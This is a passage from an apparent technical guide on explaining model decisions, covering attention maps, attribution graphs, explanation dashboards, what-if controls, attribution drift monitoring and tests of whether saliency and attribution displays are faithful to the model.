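Current models make the problem harder because they have many layers with many heads in each. *AnswerMap* scored each layer's attention map separately in one vision-language model, so a designer who shows "the attention" has to choose a layer or average them. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, which would make it look like the most important word in the prompt on a heat map. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (2025) that this weighting lets a head avoid mixing in unneeded information.

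A raw attention map is weak evidence of what influenced an answer, but attention weights are much better evidence when they are combined and calibrated against deletion experiments. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used such experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head. The weighted combination predicted the effects of new deletions about as well as methods that need many deletions for every answer, with much less computation. Schwenke and Atzmueller found something similar in small transformers. Raw attention was poor at ranking the needed inputs above irrelevant ones, but when scores for pairs of inputs were combined over many cases, those based on attention predicted the model's output better than those from any of the 13 other methods.

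### Attribution graphs

All these maps connect the input directly to the output, while an attribution graph also shows steps in between. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from features, which are internal units that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea. The graph shows these features as points and their influence on each other as arrows, from the prompt to the next word.

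In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A heat map would colour "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but it would look much the same if the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

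A graph takes far more work to make and read than a heat map. The researchers had to group the features by hand, and they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original network perfectly, so each graph includes points for influence that it can't explain. The method takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show what information passed from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model's attention heads attended to that word.

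## Putting the displays together in a dashboard

A loan officer explaining a refusal needs to see how much each input contributed to that applicant's result. A validator approving the same model needs error rates and charts of the model's behavior across all applicants. If one screen served both, each would have to search past the other's charts. A designer does better to start from the decision the user has to make, and then choose what appears first, which panels sit behind it, what the user can change and what the software records.

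### From the decision to the first view

AICare is a dashboard that hospitals in China use to estimate patients' risks, such as a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* that doctors rejected a single risk score in early interviews because it didn't show how the patient's illness had developed. The screen therefore opens with a line showing the estimated risk at every visit. A searchable list ranks the patient's test results by importance, and clicking on a result plots its history over the risk line. A third panel shows a short text from a language model, and a separate page compares the patient with others.

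In a trial of AICare, 16 clinicians rated the risk line most useful (83 out of 100) and the comparison page least useful (77). Several found the risk line messy or too narrow after drawing multiple test results over it. One obstetrician expected engineers to use the comparison page to check the model, which is a reason to move it to a different screen. The clinicians reported a lower mental workload with AICare than with a plain summary of the patient's record. But the summary had no interactive charts, so the lower workload may have come from seeing test results plotted over time rather than from the attributions. Among the eight clinicians whose results the researchers compared, accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

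A developer who is deciding what to fix should see the model's mistakes first. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes software called SAInT that works in this order. It compares the errors of several models, picks the best model and plots its predictions against the true outcomes. The developer can then click on a case that the model got badly wrong and see its LIME or SHAP values.

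Extra panels make any of these views harder to use. Bagais and Wojtusiak's *Dashboard for Machine Learning Models in Health Care* describes a website with twelve kinds of chart: four on performance, four on the importance of inputs, and four on how the output responds to an input the user selects. Most of the 15 university staff and students who answered a survey thought the charts helped them understand the model, but critics asked for fewer charts, and two people said the dashboard wasn't useful. The site shows only the 20 inputs with the highest average importance. This limit, like SHAP's default of ten rows, can hide an input that decides only a few cases, so a search box like AICare's is worth adding.

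### What belongs beside the influence charts

A chart of contributions looks just as tidy for a bad model as for a good one, so the model's error rates should be on the same screen. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested a dashboard for a small decision tree that diagnoses heart disease. The tree correctly classified about 80% of 60 test patients, but the detailed results imply that it missed 7 of the 28 who had the disease. A doctor looking at the chart for a "no disease" result needs to know how often the model misses the disease. With so few test patients, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, so the dashboard should show the number of test patients next to the percentage.

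An overall rate can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. If a bank's model is correct for 95% of 900 established customers and 60% of 100 applicants with little credit history, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. The global bar chart might look normal too, because the 900 established customers dominate the averages.

A dashboard should show how uncertain each estimate is. The refused woman's 38% is far above the bank's limit of 25%, but an applicant at 26% might have got a loan if the bank had trained its model on a slightly different sample of borrowers. The bars can be uncertain too. Software that estimates contributions by sampling, as Kernel SHAP does, can repeat the calculation and show how much each bar changes.

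Dates matter because models and reference data become outdated. The heart disease records in the study by Barbu and colleagues come from a collection published in 1988, so a doctor might reasonably give less weight to a chart that compares today's patient with them.

The screen should also name the attribution method, especially if it shows more than one. Schuler demonstrates SAInT on a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. For two individual passengers, LIME ranks sex among the two most influential inputs, but the global chart ranks it near the bottom. The global chart uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input when the software varies all of them over their ranges. SAInT stores sex as two inputs, one for female and one for male, and varying them separately creates passengers who are both or neither, which may partly explain the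 low rank. If both charts were labelled only "importance", a user could not tell why they disagreed. AICare's importance percentages come from an attention mechanism, so a clinician who knows SHAP would be wrong to read them as points of risk.

### The main tools

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, from the earlier hospital readmissions example, has the broadest set of tools. Minsoo (2022), in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, lists a data explorer for checking whether each group has enough cases, a fairness assessment, error analysis, feature importance, and tools for causal effects and counterfactuals, which are changed versions of a case that get a different output. The free version's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives a suggested order of work for developers: find the errors, inspect the data, generate explanations, then look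 at individual problem cases. Teams can leave out panels they don't need. The causal panel needs the most care because its estimates rest on assumptions that the data alone can't confirm.

The free library explainerdashboard puts SHAP charts, individual predictions and what-if sliders on separate tabs. Google made the What-If Tool so that people could examine a model without writing code. The paper *The What-If Tool* lists typical questions, such as how a change to one case would affect its prediction and whether the model performs differently for historically marginalised people. The tool can also compare two models side by side.

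Of the three, explainerdashboard has the clearest signs of current maintenance, which matters because an unmaintained dashboard can stop working when the modelling software changes. Version 0.5.2 came out on 25 January 2026, according to *oegedijk/explainerdashboard* (2026). Among other repairs, it corrected how the library reads the base score from recent versions of XGBoost, which the SHAP calculation needs to start properly.

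Microsoft directs its cloud customers to the Responsible AI dashboard. When Smith (2025) asked in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* where some older charts had gone, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the company had retired them that March and that users should switch to the dashboard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI with Azure* also offers a scorecard that presents the results to business readers. For the free version, RepositoryStats' *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox* listed July 2024 as the date of the latest release in January 2025, so a team should look for a newer one before adopting it.

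The What-If Tool looks dormant, so it is a poor choice for a new project that has to last. Its latest release was in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*, and in May 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed no code changes since September 2024.

### What-if controls

A what-if slider changes an input and reruns the model. Like the effect curve for the refused woman's debts, it tests the model's response directly.

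Moving one slider leaves the others where they are, which can mislead the user when the inputs are related. The woman earns £32,000 and owes £14,400. If her pay rose to £36,000, her debts would be exactly 40% of her income, and the bank would lend to her. But when she moves the income slider to £36,000, the debts slider stays at 45%, which implies another £1,800 of debt, and the screen still shows 38%. She would conclude that a pay rise wouldn't help, which is wrong even as a description of the bank's own model.

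The designer can fix this example by asking for debts in pounds and letting the software recalculate the percentage. But most links between inputs aren't arithmetic. Someone who moves an age slider from 50 to 19 and leaves "years in current job" at 30 has described an impossible person, and the model will still return a number. Limiting each slider to values in the data doesn't prevent this, because both 19 and 30 occur there. Barbu and colleagues limit their automatic counterfactuals in this way and describe the results as clinically plausible, but the limits only guarantee that each value is plausible by itself. A better safeguard is to show how many past cases resemble the altered one and grey out the result if there are none.

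Bagais and Wojtusiak try to detect the influence of correlated inputs by drawing some charts twice, once with real patients and once with invented patients whose inputs vary independently. When they fixed the number of major blood vessels visible on a scan, predictions leaned to one side for the real patients but not for the invented ones, so they suspected that correlations with other inputs had produced the pattern. The comparison is a useful warning sign, but many of the invented patients couldn't exist.

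Sliders also give the impression that changing an input in real life would change the real outcome. The heart disease model uses the patient's maximum heart rate during exercise. Moving that slider can change the diagnosis on the screen, but it doesn't show whether a faster heart rate would clear the patient's arteries. The label "The model's estimate would be 30%" is therefore safer than "Risk falls to 30%".

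Participants in the study by Barbu and colleagues wanted simpler controls, including a button to restore the patient's real values, normal ranges beside the inputs and a clearer signal when a change affected the prediction. One participant from Estonian primary care pointed out that doctors there measure cholesterol in mmol/L, while the screen used mg/dL. Family doctors there also have no access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major vessels, so they couldn't use the model as it stood.

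### Records and attribution drift

A bank that may have to defend a decision should record what its employee saw: the model version, the input values, the output, the contributions, the method and the reference data. It should mark what-if results as hypothetical so that nobody later mistakes them for the real applicant's results. *Clarify availability change*, a notice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers who need an audit trail to keep the SHAP values and effect curves that its SageMaker Clarify software has produced.

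Stored attributions also allow a team to check whether the inputs' influence is changing, which engineers call attribution drift. Suppose inputs A, B and C have average attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the training data. Clarify compares their order with the order in live data, using a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines it as

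$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $f_i$ is the input in position $i$ in the training data, $f'_i$ is the input in that position in the live data, and $a$ is always the attribution from the training data. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.6 + 0.189 + 0.05 = 0.839. If the live order is A, C, B, the top is 0.6 + 0.063 + 0.15 = 0.813, and the score is 0.97. Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

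| Live order | Top of the fraction | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.839 | 1.00 | no |
| A, C, B | 0.813 | 0.97 | no |
| B, A, C | 0.729 | 0.87 | yes |
| B, C, A | 0.663 | 0.79 | yes |

Changes at the top of the ranking lower the score most. An alert shows that the order has changed substantially, but it doesn't show why. It also doesn't show which inputs moved, because, as AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains, the software calculates one score for all of them together.

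An alert also doesn't prove that the model has become worse. In the loan example, suppose three quarters of next month's applicants resemble applicant C, whose only problem is high debts, and the rest resemble applicant A, who has no problems. With the same reference data, the average attribution rises from 3.5 points to 5.75 for debts, falls from 6.5 to 4.75 for missed payments, and stays at 4 for income. The score is 0.89, so the bank gets an alert, although its model hasn't changed and may be as accurate as before.

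The absence of an alert is weak evidence that the model is working well. If the attributions of A, B and C changed to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the score would still be 1, because the order is the same. A team can detect this change by plotting the average SHAP value of each input, which Clarify also publishes, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. But no chart of attributions would show a change in how borrowers behave. If a recession made people with clean records start to default, but the same kinds of people kept applying, every attribution would stay the same while the model made more errors. To detect this, the bank would have to compare predictions with actual defaults, which may take a year or more to appear.

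Amazon closed Clarify and Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks on a schedule, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs everyone else to open-source replacements, which can match predictions with outcomes that arrive late and calculate results for separate groups. One replacement's default alarm for changes in the input data goes off when more than 30% of inputs have drifted, and another's when more than 5% have. In a model with 20 inputs, seven would have to drift to trigger the first alarm and two to trigger the second. A bank would do better to set its own thresholds after seeing how much its figures vary in ordinary months.

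### User studies of dashboards and chat assistants

Studies of how people use these dashboards are small. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation screens of DashAI, free software for training models without programming. Their 20 participants, half of them new to machine learning, had to produce and interpret a partial dependence plot, a permutation importance chart and a Kernel SHAP chart. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. Kernel SHAP was the hardest, with 16 of the 20 participants succeeding, but in a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

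Participants were about equally satisfied whether they worked through the three explanations one by one or all together. Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, who wanted more detail, but that difference could be due to chance. Novices also reported more trust, although the trust questionnaire had weak internal consistency, so its questions may not all have measured the same thing. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system, although Abarca and colleagues conclude that they did.

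Some developers let users ask questions in a chat so that they don't have to search for the right panel. The Explainability Assistant uses a language model to turn a typed question into instructions for the software that calculates predictions and attributions. Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, compared it with explainerdashboard, using a model that forecasts a building's electricity consumption. Three energy specialists answered five questions with each tool. They got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the assistant, a difference of one answer. All three found the assistant easy to use and said they would use it again. However, they had all used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on similar questions before trying the assistant.

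Barbu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the heart disease model and varied the order. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of improper AI use or other misconduct. The remaining five rated the assistant higher for ease of use and clarity, typically by two points out of five, but typical trust ratings were equal.

One question in that study exposed a serious fault in the dashboard's layout. Participants had to name the input that contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. All five instead named the top input for the model as a whole when they used the dashboard, while four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. The two tools used different patients, so one question may have been harder, but two participants wrote that they couldn't tell which chart applied. Hiding the global chart whenever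 someone opens a single case would remove the confusion without requiring a chat assistant.

Chat also introduced a new kind of error. When Barbu and colleagues asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant said it was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, although the decision tree made every diagnosis. Someone who makes this mistake might trust a diagnosis because the chat is fluent.

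The assistant can also misunderstand the request. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, and the best one chose the right action and details 90% of the time. The model in their user study got 87% right overall, but only 2 of the 15 requests that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. When the user didn't specify a patient, some of the other models picked patient 0 or 1 without saying so, so a doctor could receive a correct explanation of the wrong person's prediction. Most of the six were small or cheap models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. With any model, the software can prevent patient mix-ups by requiring a patient number and printing it above every answer.

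The assistant can't misquote results because its language model never receives them. Instead, the software inserts the numbers into fixed templates. This also means the model can't tailor its answer to the results, and one participant complained of getting ranked tables when they had asked for the single most important factor. AICare does give its language model the findings to summarise. One obstetrician liked the summary as a quick consultation note, while a senior kidney specialist called it "boilerplate". All three people Barbu and colleagues interviewed wanted chat and charts in the same tool, which would let a doctor check the text against the numbers.

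## Testing whether a display reflects the model

A clear, well-labelled heat map or bar chart can still misrepresent the model. Suppose a model detects pneumonia mainly by recognising a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A heat map that highlights the lungs would be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but it would be wrong about the model. A map that highlights the label would be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, even though it would look absurd. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

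### Agreement with experts' markings

Researchers often evaluate heat maps by asking experts to outline the important area and measuring how much of it the map covers. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested seven methods this way, using outlines by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

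These results are a good reason not to use such maps to locate disease precisely, but they don't show whether the maps were faithful to the model. The overlap score is equally low whether a map misses the outline because the method misrepresented the model or because the model used another part of the picture.

A high score can mislead too. In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model to produce maps that match human markings, hoping that it will then use the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing up to 95% of the time. Training the model to place its attributions on the clothing raised the share that fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average. But this training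 improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcuts were assigned at random and no longer helped. Changing the training pictures, for example by showing the clothing alone, improved it by up to 4.8 points.

In one case, the original maps correctly pointed to the square that the model was using. After guided training, the model relied more on the clothing and the maps shifted towards it, but the maps scored worse for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the model's reliance on it increased. Developers can also deliberately build models whose attributions look harmless, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn supervisors that misleading explanations can appear plausible.

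### Randomising the weights

A checker can begin by finding out whether a map depends on the model at all. What a neural network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed destroying them step by step:

1. Calculate the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and calculate the map again.
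3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by correlating their rankings of the pixels.

A method fails if its map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, because a random network has learned nothing. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Two methods failed: guided backpropagation, a version of gradients that discards negative slopes while working back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that brought out the tiger cat's stripes. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using any model.

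A bird's shape stayed visible in the integrated gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network's layers. The map's correlation with the original stayed fairly high if they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone looking at a map without signs could therefore mistake a random network for a trained one.

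The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a new network on them and compared its maps with the original ones. This version of the test suits models without layers of weights. A bank could shuffle "repaid" and "defaulted" among its past borrowers, refit its model and check that the bars change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found that a method can fail the weight test because of the pictures used rather than a flaw in the method. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a certain group. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one,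 so it passed the test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two more problems with the randomisation test. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noisy maps don't resemble each other. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, and the test counts that resemblance against it. In one network, the outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomised a layer near the top. Guided backpropagation also did better than plain gradients when the researchers covered parts of the picture, despite its poor result on the randomisation test.

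The test is therefore useful for rejecting a method but not for ranking the ones that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other measures. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather, randomises the weights with five seeds (the starting numbers for a random process) and compares each map with the raw input. That comparison is worth adopting because it can reveal when a map mostly reproduces the input.

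### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

If the attributions are faithful, removing the inputs with the highest scores should change the output more than removing the same number at random. Suppose we remove an input for the refused woman by setting it to the value that adds no risk. Removing the missed payment, her highest-scored input, lowers her estimated risk by 24 points, from 38% to 14%. Removing her debts lowers it by 16 points, and removing her income changes nothing because it already adds no risk. Removing one of the three inputs at random would lower the estimate by 13.3 points on average, so her chart passes the test.

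To test a heat map of a photograph, the checker replaces the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest with a neutral colour, then the top 30%, and so on, and plots the model's output or accuracy at each stage. The heat map method fails the test if the output or accuracy falls just as fast when pixels are replaced at random.

The main objection, as with sliding grey squares, is that the model may fail because the altered picture is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way classified 63.53% of such pictures correctly. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the pictures being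 unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test picture, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better. One averages the squares of the copies, and the other calculates their variance.

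Retraining creates a different problem, because the map doesn't explain the new network. As in the earlier city and postcode example, a retrained model can switch to another input that carries the same information, so a correct chart appears to fail. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting inputs in stages and looking for the sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant ones are gone.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph without using any information about a model. Networks retrained on photographs with scattered pixels deleted reached 71% accuracy, but those retrained on photographs with one solid rectangle deleted reached only 28%, because neighbouring pixels can't fill in for a missing block. Blurring a map makes ROAR delete solid areas, and this improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons,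 although blurring can't add information about the model. A fairer control would move the map's own highlighted shape to random places in the picture and delete the pixels there.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes how to avoid retraining by including altered examples in the original training data, so that inputs with deletions resemble the data the model was trained on. This works only if the team plans for it before training. For a model already in use, the best option is to replace the deleted inputs in several ways, such as with grey, blur or values from other cases, and check whether the result stays the same.

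### Data with a known answer

Another approach is to build a problem in which the checker already knows which inputs the model uses. For tabular data, the checker can write the model as a formula. A bank could add a column that its loan formula ignores, such as the day of the week someone applied, and check that interventional SHAP assigns it an attribution of zero.

Nobody can write a short formula for recognising a dog, so researchers plant a clue in the training pictures instead. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. A third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all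 three. The scores below are the chance, in percent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Tested with useful watermark | Tested with useless watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful watermark | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Useless watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row scored 13 points lower when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they had learned to rely on it. A faithful map should therefore give the watermark much more weight in those networks than in the ones that had learned to ignore it.

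Clark and colleagues compared the average attribution in the watermark area with the average over the whole picture, using the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They tried five methods: integrated gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, an older gradient-like method called deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

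The watermark area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network was trained with useful or useless watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without any watermarks. An edge detector also picked it out. The researchers concluded that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much something stands out visually.

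They then stored the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The networks performed about as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the watermarked area's share of the attribution. The same happened with integrated gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. The baseline is one likely reason, because if it is zero, reversing the numbers changes which pixels are far from it.

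A second study used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the data, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were brighter, so lightness was a clue. Networks trained on this version scored 96.8, but only 64.3 on pictures where lightness was uninformative. Yet four of the five methods, all except deconvolution, assigned more importance to lightness in bright pictures than in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

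These results are limited to one type of network and default settings, and they don't cover Grad-CAM. The researchers also ignored the signs of the attributions, where Adebayo and colleagues saw integrated gradients respond most to randomisation. Some of the attribution to unfamiliar watermarks was probably justified, because networks trained without a watermark did slightly worse on pictures that contained it. A network might also process a useless watermark to cancel its effect on the rest of the picture.

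The espresso and baboon pictures were more encouraging because the two objects were about equally prominent, so prominence alone couldn't explain why the right one was highlighted. But Yona and Greenfeld showed only a handful of examples, while Clark and colleagues measured the effect over whole test sets. Even with the limits, the tiny difference between useful and useless watermarks is hard to dismiss. A watermark highlighted on a map is weak evidence that the model relies on it, and the same may be true of a bright lesion on a scan. The direct check is to remove the object from many pictures and run the model again.

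### Repeating the calculation

The last test is to repeat the calculation with a new random seed, different reference data or a slightly different input, and compare the results. The refused woman's exact Shapley values for three sets of past applicants show how much the reference data can matter.

| Reference data | Missed payment | Debts | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four past applicants | +16 | +10 | −4 |
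| Only A and C, who have higher incomes | +22 | +6 | 0 |
| Only D, who had also missed a payment | 0 | +16 | −8 |

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines several ways to compare such rankings. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts an input only if it also has the same position in both. With $k = 2$, the first two rows score 1 on both measures, even though their bars have different lengths. The first and third rows share only debts, so their feature agreement is 0.5. Debts rank second in one row and first in the other, so the two rows' rank agreement is 0.

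Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and without ties it equals

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s two positions and $n$ is the number of inputs. Between the first and third rows, the missed payment moves by two places and the other inputs by one each, so $r = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

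All three rows are correct, because they compare the woman with different people. But only sampling error can cause differences between random seeds. If debts get +10 in one run of Kernel SHAP and +6 in the next, with the same reference data, the software needs more samples. Until it has them, the chart shouldn't rank two inputs whose bars differ by less than 4.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list drastic changes in an explanation after small changes in the input among the weaknesses of explanation methods, but such changes are sometimes right. If the woman's debts fell from 41% of her income to 40%, her estimated risk would drop from 38% to 22%, and her bar for debts would go from +10 to −3. The chart would be faithfully showing a step in the model. A large change in the bars is worrying when the model's output barely moves, especially if it also barely moves for the input values in between.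 A display can also easily be stable without being faithful, as a map would be if it always coloured the centre of the picture.

### When methods disagree

People who run several explanation methods on the same decision often get conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One participant described two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

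The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

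Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the defendant data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. The two pairs disagreed, which makes sense because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually meaningless to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct without first stating their assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. But if two programs are supposed to calculate the same Shapley values from the same reference data and their results disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate.

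Data scientists don't seem to have a principled way to choose between conflicting charts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of such charts and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When one of the charts came from Kernel SHAP, people chose it about two thirds of the time.

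*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a dashboard less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. Agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients also doesn't show how a score would respond to a change in an input, because the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both methods.

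Clinicians may be less troubled than data scientists when explanation methods disagree. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who were shown alerts for two deteriorating patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method's three factors didn't include it. The clinicians weren't very concerned as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway.

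That attitude is reasonable when an alert only brings a nurse to the bedside. But every alert in the study was correct, so the study didn't test whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert. Twelve of the 14 participants also said or implied that they trust a system more when it fits their own reasoning. If they choose between explanations this way, they will choose the more plausible one, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

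### Equally accurate models

Faithful charts can differ because they describe different models. Suppose a bank has records on 1,000 past borrowers, including whether each had missed a payment and whether each had gone overdrawn. One model predicts default from missed payments alone, and another from overdrafts alone. For 900 borrowers, both or neither of these things happened, so the models make the same predictions, which are correct for 850 of them. For the other 100, the models make opposite predictions, and each is correct for 50. Both models are therefore 90% accurate.

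A chart of the first model shows missed payments as the only influence on its decisions, and a chart of the second shows only overdrafts. Both charts would pass every test of faithfulness. The bank can't use the accuracy figures to choose between the models, yet its choice decides the outcome for 100 people. The four heart attack models that Salih and colleagues compared differed in a similar way.

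*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes reporting a range for each input, from the lowest to the highest permutation importance among all models of a given type that predict almost as well as the best one. The range for missed payments here would start at zero, because the overdraft model ignores them. A rougher check is to train the same kind of model ten times, with different seeds and samples of borrowers, and plot all ten bars for each input. If the bars for missed payments vary widely, the bank can still use its chosen model's chart to explain a refusal, but it shouldn't tell its managers that missed payments are the best predictor of default.

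## Finding faults in a model with these displays

The strongest argument for influence displays is that people have used them to catch faults that accuracy scores had not revealed. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on test cases drawn from the same collection as its training data. If many of the horse photographs in that collection carry a caption, the caption appears in both the training and test sets, so a model that recognises the caption instead of the horse still scores well.

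A suspicious display doesn't settle the matter, so a careful investigation takes several steps:

1. Look at many cases. If a shortcut appears in a fifth of the pictures, ten random pictures have an 11% chance of not including it. If it appears in 1%, even a hundred pictures have a 37% chance of not including it.
2. Group similar maps, so that a person can examine a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps.
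3. Form a suspicion that an experiment could disprove, such as "the caption makes the model answer 'horse'".
4. Alter the suspected input and nothing else. Removing it should weaken the answer, adding it to other cases should produce the answer, and an equally large change elsewhere should do neither.
5. Test the model on data from elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work.
6. Only then conclude that the model uses the shortcut. A fall in accuracy on outside data supports this conclusion but can have other causes.

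### Asthma and pneumonia

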